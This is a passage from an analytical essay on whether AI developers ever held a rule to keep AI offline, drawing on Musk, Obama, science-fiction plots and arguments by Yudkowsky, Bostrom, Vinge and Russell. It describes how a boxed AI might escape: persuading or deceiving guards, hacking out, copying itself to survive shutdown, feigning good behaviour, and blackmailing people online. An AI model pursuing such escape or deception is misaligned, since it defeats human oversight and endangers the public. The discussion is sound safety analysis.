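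*Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, made a different objection. Even if a box could hold a superintelligence, other people, such as terrorists, could still build a dangerous AI and let it out on purpose or through carelessness. Someone replied that this added to Bostrom's reason for worry but didn't replace it, because boxing would still be extremely unsafe even if only one team in the world could build such a machine. I think both are right, and the first point applies directly to a rule about the internet. An air gap protects the world from only one machine, so every developer would have to keep the rule, and Robotica broke it to get ahead with a handwriting product.

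### Musk and the network

In July 2017, the entrepreneur Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that people wouldn't react to AI until they saw robots killing people in the street. GeekWire reported that he then called "deep intelligence in the network" the most dangerous thing, and said it could start a war with fake news, fake press releases and forged emails.

Musk gave the example of an AI told to maximize the value of an investment portfolio that contains a lot of defense stocks. The AI routes a passenger jet over a conflict zone and sends the fighters there an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead. He was alluding to the Malaysia Airlines plane shot down over Ukraine in 2014, but he stressed that he did not think an AI had been involved.

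Fortune (2017) described Musk's concern as AI that "lives in the network". The AI in this scenario is already online when the trouble starts, with no earlier stage in which it is kept isolated and someone decides to connect it. Musk was comparing it with killer robots to argue that an AI needs no body to do harm, much as Tegmark did in *Life 3.0* that year. Neither remark covers a machine that is offline.

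The AI in Musk's example is also much less capable than Turry. A person with some stolen passwords could forge the emails and send the tip, and the hardest part is probably redirecting the plane. The AI is dangerous because it can act online and has a crude goal, and nobody checks how it pursues that goal. Connecting a weaker machine to the internet could therefore do far more damage than the "ordinary risks" assumed in both the strong and the weak claim. If Musk was right, the threshold is lower than Barrat, Urban or Bostrom suggested, and a rule about superintelligence would come too late.

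Musk asked for regulation. In e-Discovery Team's partial transcript, *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he calls for a regulator who could tell all the companies to pause until they had made sure their AI was safe. He thought companies couldn't pause on their own, because competitors that built AI would crush any company that didn't. According to KQED, he told the governors that waiting to regulate until something went wrong would be too late. None of these accounts reports him asking for AI to be kept offline. The transcript is labeled as full, but it leaves out the whole passage about the network.

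### Somebody close to the power cord

The usual reassuring reply was that people could simply unplug the machine. US President Barack Obama gave the best-known version in a conversation with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, which Wired published online on October 12, 2016, according to MIT News. Ito said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would first take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord" to yank it out when they saw general AI about to happen.

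He was joking about the power cord, and the text of the interview hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research center at Oxford, marks a laugh in the middle of the remark. Just before it, he had talked more seriously about hostile governments and other groups using AI to break into computer systems, which he saw as an extension of existing cybersecurity work. But many people have had the same idea seriously, and Urban admitted that it was one of his own first questions.

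The idea works only if somebody notices in time. Ito's breakthroughs would give plenty of warning if they came one by one over several years. Barrat's scientists have a few hours, and Urban's engineers get no warning because Turry makes sure they don't. In each story, the author gives the person beside the plug no reason to pull it until it's too late. People disagreed about whether real AI would develop that way.

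In his TED talk, Bostrom argued partly that people might not want to pull the plug on an AI. "Where is the off switch to the Internet?" he asked. The internet could presumably be shut down, but so much depends on it that the damage would be enormous. He also asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never switched off humanity, although they had good reasons to. Humans can see a threat coming and plan around it, and so could a superintelligence. Urban compared pulling the plug to a spider planning to starve a human by withholding its web, as though people had no other way to get food.

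The most concrete argument that people couldn't just unplug the machine is that it might no longer be in one place. Turry copies its code to cloud servers during its hour online so that disconnecting or destroying the computer at Robotica won't matter. Barrat's machine does the same once it escapes. This argument works only if the machine has already been online. Before the escape, Barrat's AI chooses its tactics carefully to avoid frightening the humans into unplugging it. Even with a thousand times human intelligence, it can still be shut down as long as it exists on only one computer.

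## Did films and novels treat connection as the decisive moment?

In *Transcendence*, released in April 2014, a dying scientist's mind runs on a computer, and his wife connects it to the internet. Urban's story, in which Turry gets an hour online, came out nine months later. Many of his readers had probably already met the idea in the film or in something older.

Stories about powerful machine minds follow at least three patterns. In some, the turning point comes when the mind connects to a network or escapes into one. In others, the mind arises on a network, so nobody has to decide whether to connect it. In still others, the machine becomes dangerous without any network. Only the first pattern resembles the claim that an AI becomes dangerous once it is connected, and even there the machine is often dangerous beforehand.

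### Two missile computers

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) predate the internet, so the connection in them is a dedicated link between two machines. The American government has given the computer Colossus irreversible control of the country's nuclear missiles. In the film, Colossus starts by announcing that there is another such system, the Soviet Guardian, which the CIA had failed to discover.

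Colossus asks for a link to Guardian. In the film, the President agrees because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. In the novel, the designer, Charles Forbin, considers the request part of the computer's defense job. The Soviets agree too. The machines begin with simple arithmetic like 2 × 1 = 2 and are soon exchanging mathematics that nobody on either side can follow.

The two governments become alarmed and cut the link, much as Barrat's scientists disconnected the Busy Child. Colossus and Guardian demand it back. When the leaders refuse, each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and the leaders give in. In the novel, thousands of people die even though the machines destroy both missiles before they land.

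Colossus controls the missiles before it is linked to the other computer, so the connection is less decisive than it first appears. If the leaders had turned down its first request, it could have made the same threat that day. The link gives it an ally and a great deal of new science. The two machines were supposed to deter each other but now work together, so neither government can hope to use its own computer against the other one.

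Forbin does have doubts at the start of the novel, about giving a machine absolute military power. He approves the link himself.

### An archive off the net

The disaster in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) begins in an archive that has been offline for perhaps five billion years. In the prologue, a team of programmers from a human civilization called Straumli Realm has found the archive on a dead world. They move there with their families to look for secrets they can sell.

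The team tries to be careful. They bring their own computers, which they trust, and they think a network link to the outside would be risky. Their fear is that one of the Powers, superhuman beings who live in that part of the galaxy, might use the link to steal what they have found. Nobody seems to worry about what might get out through it.

The team follows the archive's recipes for building better machines and produces a local network that is faster than anything at home, "but surely safe". The network becomes a superintelligence almost without their noticing. At three days old, it is beyond anything they could imagine, and it can fake their camera pictures and messages from home.

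The lab's isolation helps the archive, presumably because visitors might have noticed that something was wrong. The archive suggested early on that supply ships stay away as a safety precaution, and none has come for six months. Vinge calls the suggestion a ruse.

When some of the humans finally flee, they shut down most of their warship's sensors so that the machine can't send the ship anything. The machine sweeps its one communications laser, too weak at that range to melt steel, over the hull until the light reaches a sensor that reports engine faults. Nobody had counted this sensor as a receiver, and the ship can't ignore it and still jump to another star. The signal therefore gets in and opens a back door that the machine had installed earlier.

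It builds the transmitters and ships it needs to spread only after this. It then takes over Straumli Realm and several other civilizations, so escaping greatly increases the number of its victims. But it was already a superintelligence before it got out, and it had already doomed everyone at the lab. As a forecast, the novel would support the weak claim at most.

His earlier story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) involves a much more modest connection. US government scientists wire a chimpanzee called Norman to an electronic memory bank and accidentally connect that bank to the government's main databank. Norman uses his new access to everything the government knows to evade the people trying to catch him. He only needs to read information, and the Omegas never worried about giving Prometheus that kind of access.

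### A satellite link and a maintenance line

*Transcendence* comes closest to treating connection as the decisive moment. Will Caster, an AI researcher, is dying after an anti-technology terrorist shoots him with a poisoned bullet, so his wife, Evelyn, copies his mind into a quantum computer. After his body dies, the copy asks for internet access so that it can learn more and become more capable. Their friend Max doesn't believe it is really Will and wants to shut it down, so Evelyn makes him leave. The terrorists then track her down, and she connects the computer to the internet by satellite before they can destroy it.

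Evelyn has a stronger reason to make the connection than Robotica's engineers did. Her husband, Will, has already died once, and if she followed a rule against connecting him, he would be destroyed along with the hardware.

Before he is connected to the internet in *Transcendence*, Will is confined to a single system and has to ask people for what he wants. Over the next two years, he builds an advanced research center in a desert town and invents new medicines, energy technology and microscopic particles. The particles heal people, but they also let him take control of the people he has healed. By then he has spread to all the networked computers in the world, and his opponents can stop him only with a virus that will also destroy technological civilization. The virus is in effect an off switch for the internet, which Bostrom asked about a year after the film came out.

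The film is still an awkward example of the claim. Will asks for the connection almost at once, so the audience never finds out what he could have done offline with more time. It is also unclear how bad the connected Will is. His particles have begun to remove pollution and disease, and he finally uploads the virus himself to save Max's life. His opponents' remedy causes the worst event in the film, the collapse of civilization.

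*The Lawnmower Man* (1992) ends roughly where the main action of *Transcendence* starts. Scientists use drugs and virtual reality to raise the intelligence of Jobe, a gardener with an intellectual disability, and he becomes brilliant and violent. He leaves his body and enters a company's mainframe, from which he plans to reach every computer system in the world. He promises that all the phones on Earth will ring when he succeeds.

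One of the scientists, Lawrence Angelo, encrypts the mainframe's outside connections to trap Jobe and then plants bombs in the building. This emergency attempt at boxing nearly works, but Jobe finds a maintenance line just before the explosion, and in the last scene the phones ring. The film builds its suspense around the moment of connection and doesn't show what he does with it. Jobe was already dangerous offline, since he had killed several people before he entered the mainframe.

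In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), nobody gets to decide whether to connect the AI to the internet. Ultron, a peacekeeping AI, wakes up while his makers are elsewhere, in a laboratory that is already online, and soon escapes through the internet. He also has a robot body, and later makes better ones, so most of the fighting is physical.

### Minds with no offline stage

In the second pattern, the mind arises on the network, so there is no act of connection for a rule to prevent. In the film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a government hacking program becomes conscious while moving through the world's networks. It wants to leave them and asks to merge with a cyborg police officer. In Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Wake* (2009), a mind called Webmind, which turns out to be friendly, emerges on the World Wide Web. A blind teenager discovers it after an implant meant to let her see the ordinary world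 shows her the web instead. Webmind had no developer who could have kept it offline.

It is less clear whether *Terminator 3* (2003) treats connection as the decisive moment. A virus is spreading through computer networks, and a US general reluctantly puts a military AI called Skynet in charge of the defense systems to remove the virus, which turns out to be Skynet itself. The heroes hope to blow up Skynet's central computer but discover that it doesn't have one, because it is software running on ordinary computers all over the world.

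The general's decision is a turning point like the one in *Colossus*, but he gives Skynet control of weapons, and Skynet already had network access. Musk's AI that "lives in the network" belongs with this group.

### Papers in front of a camera

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he copyrighted in 1994 and put online in 2002, a computer gains unlimited power without using a network. The computer, Prime Intellect, fills a former warehouse. Its designer, Lawrence, planned for ten million processors, each more than ten thousand times faster than a human nerve cell. Prime Intellect has cameras, microphones, reference works on disc and a satellite feed that lets it appear on television talk shows. It has to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or, through inaction, let them come to harm.

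The processors exchange signals instantly through the "Correlation Effect", a quirk of physics that the company funding the project can't get to work beyond six miles. When the company threatens to close the project within two months, Prime Intellect offers to extend the range and asks for the classified test data. Lawrence gets the folder from a colleague's filing cabinet and holds the sheets up to a camera.

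In less than a minute, Prime Intellect has a new theory of physics that lets it move matter wherever it likes. It lifts a briefcase, teleports a general into another building and restarts the heart of a 106-year-old woman in a nearby hospital. It needs more computing power to keep her alive, so it copies its own design into leftover silicon. About twenty minutes later it has added a meter-long block nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. It then makes every nuclear weapon in the world useless.

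When Prime Intellect reports that it has solved the physics problem, Williams writes that this "was really the moment the world changed". An air gap would not have prevented it, because the missing information was on paper, which makes this an example of the inward leak that Chalmers warned about.

For a few minutes, Lawrence could still try the circuit breakers in the basement, which puts him close to the power cord, where Obama wanted somebody to be. He thinks there is a good chance they would work, and he knows he ought to use them, but he loves the machine and can't bring himself to kill what he has spent his life creating.

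In the novel, an earlier model called Intellect 39 gives public demonstrations inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. This isolation seems meant to convince skeptics that nobody is transmitting the answers, and it has nothing to do with safety.

The escape in *Ex Machina* (2014) involves no new physics. A programmer visits his chief executive's remote house to test Ava, a robot locked in its research area. She persuades him to help her escape, kills the chief executive and leaves the programmer trapped inside. The chief executive had used data from his search engine to build her mind, so some of her understanding of people comes from stored records, as Prometheus's does. She needs a way out of the building more than an internet connection, and she gets it by talking to somebody, which is how Bostrom expected a confined superintelligence to escape.

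### The works side by side

| Work | Pattern | What connects to what? | Who decides? | How capable is it already? | What changes afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (novel 1966, film 1970) | Connection | An American missile computer to a Soviet one | Both governments, at the machines' request | It controls nuclear missiles and outdoes the CIA | The machines join forces and rule the world |
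| "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) | Connection | A chimpanzee's memory bank to a government databank | Nobody; it is an accident | An animal with artificially raised intelligence | He can look up what he needs to avoid capture |
| *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) | Connection | A mind in a mainframe to the world's computers | Jobe, against Angelo's efforts | Superhuman, and a killer | The phones ring and the film ends |
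| Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | Connection, in part | A local network to the rest of the galaxy | The machine | A superintelligence | It takes over whole civilizations |
| *Transcendence* (2014) | Connection | A copied human mind to the internet | Evelyn, under attack | At least human level | He spreads to all networked computers |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Connection | A laboratory AI to the internet | Ultron | Superhuman within moments | He escapes and builds new bodies |
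| *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) | Arises online | Nothing new | Nobody | An expert hacking program | It looks for a body |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Arises online, in part | Skynet to the defense systems | A general, under pressure | It has already spread everywhere | It starts a nuclear war |
| *Wake* (2009) | Arises online | Nothing new | Nobody | Barely conscious at first | It gets to know a teenager |
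| Williams, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (1994, online 2002) | No network needed | Nothing; it reads papers through a camera | Lawrence | Far beyond any human | It controls matter directly |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | No network needed | Nothing | Ava, with help from the programmer | About human level, and very persuasive | She walks out |

Six of these eleven works follow a pattern of connection or escape, but that proportion can't be generalized to science fiction as a whole. The works are fairly well-known titles chosen to illustrate the patterns, with some included for contrast. A different search could produce eleven films about robots that never connect to a network.

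### What a plot is evidence of

A published story shows that its central idea was available by the date it appeared. In a story from 1966, two computers ask to be linked and become uncontrollable. A 1992 film ends with ringing telephones, leaving the audience to infer that something has escaped.

Audience sizes varied enormously. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* took about $309,000 at the theaters *Variety* tracked, whereas *Age of Ultron* earned about $1.4 billion worldwide. The figures are decades apart and cover different markets, but an escape through the internet had clearly become mainstream entertainment by 2015. Some writers could assume that readers knew the older stories. In the 1994 novel, the general whom Prime Intellect has teleported says it makes Colossus "look like a pocket calculator". He probably means the fictional machine, though Britain's wartime code-breaking computer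 had the same name.

It is hard to infer from these stories what anybody believed. Thrillers need a moment that the hero can try to prevent, and connection suits them because it happens at a particular time. A machine that gets slightly better at everything for three years is much harder to film, even if it is more realistic.

Vinge's working notes, included in the annotated edition of his novel, show that he changed the timing of the prologue so that the refugees leave just as the evil mind is born. He also worried that readers would find the break-in by laser inconsistent with a later part of the book, where the same enemy fails to take over the heroes' ship. The machine's ability to cross a gap depended partly on what the plot required. Vinge also placed Earth in a region of the galaxy where true artificial intelligence is impossible, which makes it difficult to read the book as a prediction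 about Earth's computers.

Publishers and studios sometimes encouraged a more literal reading. The American edition of *Colossus* had the subtitle "A Novel of Tomorrow That Could Happen Today", and a Variety headline of May 1970 described the studio's sales slant for the film as "Science-Fact". Both were marketing for a thriller, and even someone who believed them would have learned mainly that nobody should give a computer control of missiles.

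Experts could also take a film seriously without accepting its plot. The AI researcher Stuart Russell thought some technical details in *Transcendence* were hopeless but its basic premise, superhuman AI, was quite possible. That premise is much broader than any claim about a satellite link.

These plots also don't include a standing rule to keep AI offline. Unlike Robotica's engineers, Forbin, Evelyn and Lawrence have no such rule to break, and the team at the archive is worried only about thieves. Readers who came to think that AI developers had agreed to keep their systems offline more likely got that idea from Barrat or Urban than from films.

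## What did philosophers and AI researchers argue?

In Urban's story, Turry uses its hour online to trick hundreds of people into doing small jobs for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had described a similar plan seven years earlier in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). That chapter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contain much of the reasoning behind the popular stories. They also give a better idea of how capable a machine would have to be to make much use of an internet connection.

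### What could a machine gain online?

Internet access could give an AI more computing power. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might take over a huge amount of extra hardware, or "eat the Internet", once it had reached "some brink of competence". It would first need the ability to rent other computers or break into them. It would then have to split its computation among machines that exchange data far more slowly than the parts of one computer do.

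He was unsure how much the hardware would help. He doubted that a thousand times as much hardware would bring anything like a thousand times as much intelligence, though he admitted that nobody could do the calculation. But he also thought that a small increase in hardware might support a large improvement in software, because human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees.

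His comparison with a nuclear reactor suggests how extra hardware could be decisive. In the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, each split atom led on average to 1.0006 more, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky applies the same two numbers to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 others, the total is limited:

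1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

At 1.0006, the sum has no limit.

Internet access would be the decisive step, as the strong claim holds, if an offline machine were stuck at 0.9994 for lack of hardware and a connection raised it to 1.0006. Yudkowsky doesn't make this argument, and it depends on a coincidence, because a machine well below 1 would stay below it even with a connection, and a machine already above 1 wouldn't need one. The owners of a machine just below 1 could also push it over the line without a connection, by buying more computers. Yudkowsky imagines a promising prototype that attracts $100 million, which pays for a thousand times as much computing power.

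Copies on other computers would let the machine survive a shutdown, but it would have to make them before its developers decided to switch it off. Earning money takes less ability. Prometheus earned its first money by doing dull jobs adequately, although the Omegas handled the accounts. A machine on its own would also have to open accounts and pass for a person or a company.

The AI would need people because a program can't do physical work by itself. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human and so completes a year of thought in about 31 seconds. It solves a hard problem in biochemistry, places some orders by email, and finds at least one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into doing a little manual work. He guessed that this might take a week, or about 19,500 years of thinking time for the AI, with most of the week spent waiting for people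 and deliveries. The biochemistry was the step that no human could do at the time, and the AI finishes it before sending the first email.

Yudkowsky cautioned against relying too heavily on this story, because every added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often find the detailed version more convincing. He presented the plan only as one he could think of, and expected a faster mind to find a better one.

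Finally, a machine could learn about people. It can get most of that from an offline copy of the web, but a live connection would also let it test its ideas on real people and see how they respond. In the table, the gains run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| Gain | What must the machine be able to do first? | Could it get this offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about people | Learn from text | Mostly, from stored pages |
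| Money | Do work that people will pay for, and collect the payment | Yes, if its owners sell its work |
| People to act for it | Persuade or deceive, and judge whom to approach | Only the few people it talks to |
| Copies that survive a shutdown | Obtain its own files and find computers to run them | Only if somebody carries the files out |
| Computing power | Rent or break into computers, and spread its thinking across them | Yes, if its owners buy it |

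An internet connection increases the effect of abilities a machine already has. A program that can't persuade anyone or break into anything gains nothing from being able to reach a billion people instead of ten.

Bostrom's takeover scenario, in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, has the same order of events. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes four phases:

1. Researchers build an AI that gets better and better at helping to improve itself.
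2. It takes over most of the work of improving itself, and an intelligence explosion follows.
3. It makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control.
4. It carries out the plan openly.

Internet access comes in the third phase of the book's scenario. A machine on an isolated computer might persuade its guards to give it access to an internet port, or hack its way out. It could then spread online to gain hardware and knowledge, and earn or steal money to buy more. By this phase it has already been through an intelligence explosion and may have what Bostrom calls superpowers, in fields such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8* explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so the guards could be dealing with a machine more persuasive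 than all of humanity.

### Why any channel might be enough

A machine as persuasive as that might not need a port at all. Several authors argued that for a clever enough machine, the internet is one exit among many. Put together, their argument goes like this:

1. People build a machine because they want something from it, such as answers, designs or at least the chance to watch it.
2. Whatever they receive from it can change what they do.
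3. A clever enough machine can choose its output so that they do what it wants.
4. Getting out would help it achieve almost any goal it has.
5. So a clever enough machine that people make any use of can get out, with or without an internet connection.

Chalmers's 2010 discussion of his sealed simulation supports the first three steps. The fourth step is the argument by Omohundro and Bostrom that Tegmark illustrated with the kindergartners.

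Vinge had argued for the third step in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, a year after his novel about the archive. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, he wrote, the reader could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

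Five years for this prisoner would be about two and a half minutes for the masters, long enough to read a page or two. The prisoner can plan each message very carefully but can't make the masters read it faster. If they take a day to act on the advice, the prisoner waits more than 2,700 years. Vinge thought that a mind like this would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, so masters who answered one message a month might outlast it.

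Vinge would not have found this very reassuring. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and thought people should base their guesses on a "strongly" superhuman one, which would think better as well as faster. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give a very fast dog any human insight. Speed presumably wouldn't help the dog escape confinement either. The argument depends on a machine that understands people extremely well, which speed alone doesn't provide.

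Bostrom discussed the same problem in chapter 9. In a 2014 commentary for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, the philosopher John Danaher suggested that a Faraday cage might stop the AI from using radio waves, a method Bostrom later mentioned in his TED talk. There is some way to close every hardware gap that people can think of.

The people who read the output are much harder to secure. In *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*, an article about Bostrom's views, Popular Science warned that human beings "are not secure systems", especially against a superintelligence. Bostrom raised the same difficulty in a speech reported in Elektor's *Can We Control Superior Artificial Intelligence?*, saying that even if the box had no internet access, people would still have to communicate with the machine inside.

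There was little evidence on whether guards would give in. In 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two private text conversations with people who were confident they would not let it out. Both let him out. He later played three more rounds for larger stakes and won only one. He never published the conversations, and a human player can't test how persuasive a superintelligence would be. The results suggest that some people are easier to persuade than they expect, and that others can hold out against a determined human for a couple of hours.

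### Not enough, or no use at all?

Even if every premise is true, the argument proves only that a clever enough machine can get out. It doesn't establish how clever the machine must be, how long the escape would take or how often an attempt would fail. An air gap that wouldn't stop every machine could therefore still be well worth having.

The third premise is also less certain than it looks, because skill helps only where there is room to use it. The best player in the world can't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, and there may likewise be guards whom no message would persuade. Bostrom and Vinge would presumably reply that a conversation leaves far more room for skill than tic-tac-toe does. That is true of an open conversation, but less obviously true when the machine can output only a few numbers.

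Isolation also changes whom the machine can talk to. In Yudkowsky's story, it needs to find "at least one" suitable person online. Suppose that one person in a million would help a strange machine for money. There is about a 1 in 50,000 chance that a building with 20 staff contains such a person, while a billion people online would include about a thousand. Unlike the guards, strangers online would also not know that they were dealing with an AI. Even if any human channel could be enough, a channel to everybody is much better for the machine than a channel to a few trained people.

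Delaying an escape also has value. Suppose that a confined machine has a 1 percent chance each day of persuading its guards to release it. After 69 days, there is an even chance that it is still confined. If the guards restrict conversation enough to reduce the daily chance to 0.1 percent, it takes about 693 days to reach even odds. These figures assume that the machine stays equally persuasive. In a fast takeoff, the daily chance could rise from 1 percent to near certainty within two days.

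Even the writers most pessimistic about confining an AI in a "box" did not argue against doing so. Yudkowsky wrote that the "indispensable protection" is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, and that without it, no additional defense can be regarded as safe. Shortly afterward, he added that he did not mean it should be the only precaution. His main reason for assuming a nearly all-powerful machine was that an AI that would be safe with unlimited power should be safe with less, just as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars. Designing an AI as though every box will fail does not rule out also putting it in one.

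Bostrom took a similar view. In *Superintelligence*, he describes limits on what a machine can do as temporary and auxiliary measures, useful while people work out how to give it the right goals. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, more bluntly presents shaping the machine's motives as the only method with a chance of preventing a takeover. That can be true in the long run even if boxing prevents a takeover for the first six months.

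People could use those months to watch the machine and test it, but Yudkowsky gave a reason why the tests might mislead them. He told a story, which he warned may be apocryphal, about a program meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It sorted the test photographs perfectly, then failed in the Pentagon's trials. All the pictures of tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the program had learned to recognize clouds. He feared that an AI might likewise seem to work while it was weaker than its programmers and turn out to have the wrong goals once it was stronger. A year of good behavior offline would show how the machine acts when it can do very little, but it would be weaker evidence of how the machine would act with access to a billion computers.

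A rule against connecting AI to the internet is also weaker if there are many developers. Yudkowsky distinguishes plans that need a majority to cooperate from plans that a single defector can ruin, and he calls the second kind unworkable. He doesn't apply this distinction to internet access, but the rule would be a plan of the second kind if one connected superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. If 20 developers each had an independent 95 percent chance of keeping their AI offline, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Vinge was also pessimistic about laws against building superintelligent machines at all. He thought the advantages of automation were so compelling that anyone who gave them up would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

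### Russell's oracle

Stuart Russell was more willing than Vinge to rely on isolation, at least for a while. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he discusses simple solutions that people often suggest, including switching the machine off and putting it in a box. He was most interested in a box containing an "oracle", an AI that may be extremely intelligent but can only answer questions with yes, no or a probability. It can read everything that humans know but can't send anything out over the internet.

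Russell thought that a trustworthy oracle would be enormously valuable, because people could ask it about things like the causes of a disease. He also saw serious problems:

- The oracle would try to understand its own situation, including the computers it runs on and the people who ask the questions.
- If its goal is to answer accurately and quickly, it has a reason to acquire more computing power, and to influence its questioners so that they ask only easy questions.
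- Nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, let alone a superintelligence.

He thought some of these problems might be solvable, for example if people could prove mathematically that each answer followed from the information the oracle had. Researchers examined such restrictions in more detail in a small technical literature on isolation.

Russell then described a 2018 workshop on what people would do if they knew for certain that superintelligence would arrive within a decade. His answer was to persuade developers to build an oracle instead of a machine that acts in the world, and to spend the time making the oracle as safe as possible. He thought developers might agree because an oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, and that it would almost certainly be easier to control. He recommended isolation as an emergency measure even though he could list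 ways it might fail, so this is a clear case of the weak claim.

His proposal depends more on restricting the oracle's output than on keeping it offline. A yes-or-no answer can convey only one of two messages, and twenty such answers can convey one of about a million. A short English sentence can convey far more than that, so an oracle has much less room to charm or bribe anybody than a machine that writes letters. The oracle can still do harm with one word. If doctors ask whether a drug is safe and it wrongly answers yes, they may give the drug to millions of people.

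### Danger without a clever machine

Some people, partly including Vinge, thought networks were dangerous for reasons that had little to do with a confined AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. He thought the internet, as a combination of people and machines, was developing faster than the other routes he listed and might reach superhuman intelligence first. A rule for AI laboratories would not prevent this, because the mind would be the network itself, including its human users.

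The security expert Bruce Schneier's book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018) is about the risks of connecting everyday objects such as cars to the internet. In a 2023 blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he reprinted an earlier passage saying he was "less worried about AI". He did worry about driverless cars and robot soldiers, but he thought most of their risks already existed in internet-connected cars with drivers and in existing autonomous weapons.

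Schneier was especially concerned about devices that directly affect the physical world and are open to "class breaks". A class break is an attack on a flaw shared by all devices of one type, so whoever finds the flaw can attack them all. If a thousand cars are online and share a flaw, a criminal can sabotage them all remotely instead of having to visit each one, as with ordinary cars.

For devices like these, connection can be the decisive step, so Schneier's warning is closer to the strong claim than anything in Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But the human attacker supplies the intelligence, and the car needs none. His warning also matters for the argument about AI, because an AI that got online could reach the same badly secured cars. Keeping every AI behind an air gap would still leave those cars open to human attackers.

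Other critics doubted that a superintelligent machine would ever exist. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent AI researchers found his basic views implausible or thought them a distraction from nearer problems. AI systems of the time could barely guide a robot to open a door. One leading researcher said that he didn't worry about the danger for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. For someone who thought this, a rule against connecting a superintelligence to the internet had no practical use, but that doesn't mean these researchers would have thought it safe to connect one.

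Schneier was calm about AI because he expected people to see new dangers coming. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who joked that quite annoying machines would come before "really grumpy" ones, and belligerent ones long after those. If problems did grow gradually like this, developers could safely connect early machines to the internet and start worrying when later ones became more hostile. Yudkowsky thought people might miss the signs, because they tend to regard anything less intelligent than a stupid human as stupid. He imagined an AI that seems stupid for years because it can't speak fluently or write scientific papers, then goes from below the village idiot to beyond Einstein in about a month. He didn't think this exact scenario was plausible, mainly because he expected less steady growth.

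## How widespread was the rule, and did anyone follow it?

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell all discussed isolation as a precaution for a machine that nobody had built. In the spring of 2023, Tegmark described it as common knowledge that the AI industry had inherited and then ignored. If he was right, there should be evidence of the rule beyond thought experiments, in the documents where researchers set out their priorities and in how they ran their programs.

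### Tegmark's two lists

In his TIME article of April 25, 2023, Tegmark wrote that developers of powerful AI should not teach it to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public API (an interface that lets other people's programs use it) or start an arms race. He presented this list as a summary of "the conventional past wisdom on how to avoid an intelligence explosion", then accused the industry of "violating all of these rules".

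Tegmark's accusation is much firmer than his introduction, which describes a summary somebody might write rather than a rule somebody had adopted. He names nobody who had adopted the rule. He links to surveys, papers and interviews throughout the article, but the list itself contains no links.

Tegmark's reason for the internet rule is also unusual. He wrote "let it learn only the minimum needed to help us", rather than how to manipulate people or gain power, whereas Barrat and Urban worried mostly about what a machine would do once it was online. If the danger is what the machine reads, an offline copy of the web is nearly as bad as a live connection. Tegmark's own Omegas would have broken the rule on the first day, when they let Prometheus read Wikipedia and a few million books. The list is supposed to prevent an intelligence explosion, but the Omegas' air gap did not prevent one.

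He gave a second version that spring to the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to an automatic transcript of a clip called *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake* (2023), he described what "a lot of safety researchers have been saying for many years" about the most dangerous things to do with an AI. He listed teaching it to write code first and connecting it to the internet second, by which he meant letting it visit websites, "download stuff on its own and talk to people". This worry is broader than the one in TIME because it covers sending information live as well as reading it.

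The third item also differed, so only coding and the internet appear on both lists. Tegmark told Fridman that Russell had long argued against letting AI learn about human psychology, and gave Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases as an example of what it should not read. Russell may well have said this somewhere, but the oracle he recommended in *Human Compatible* could read everything that humans know, which would include Kahneman's book.

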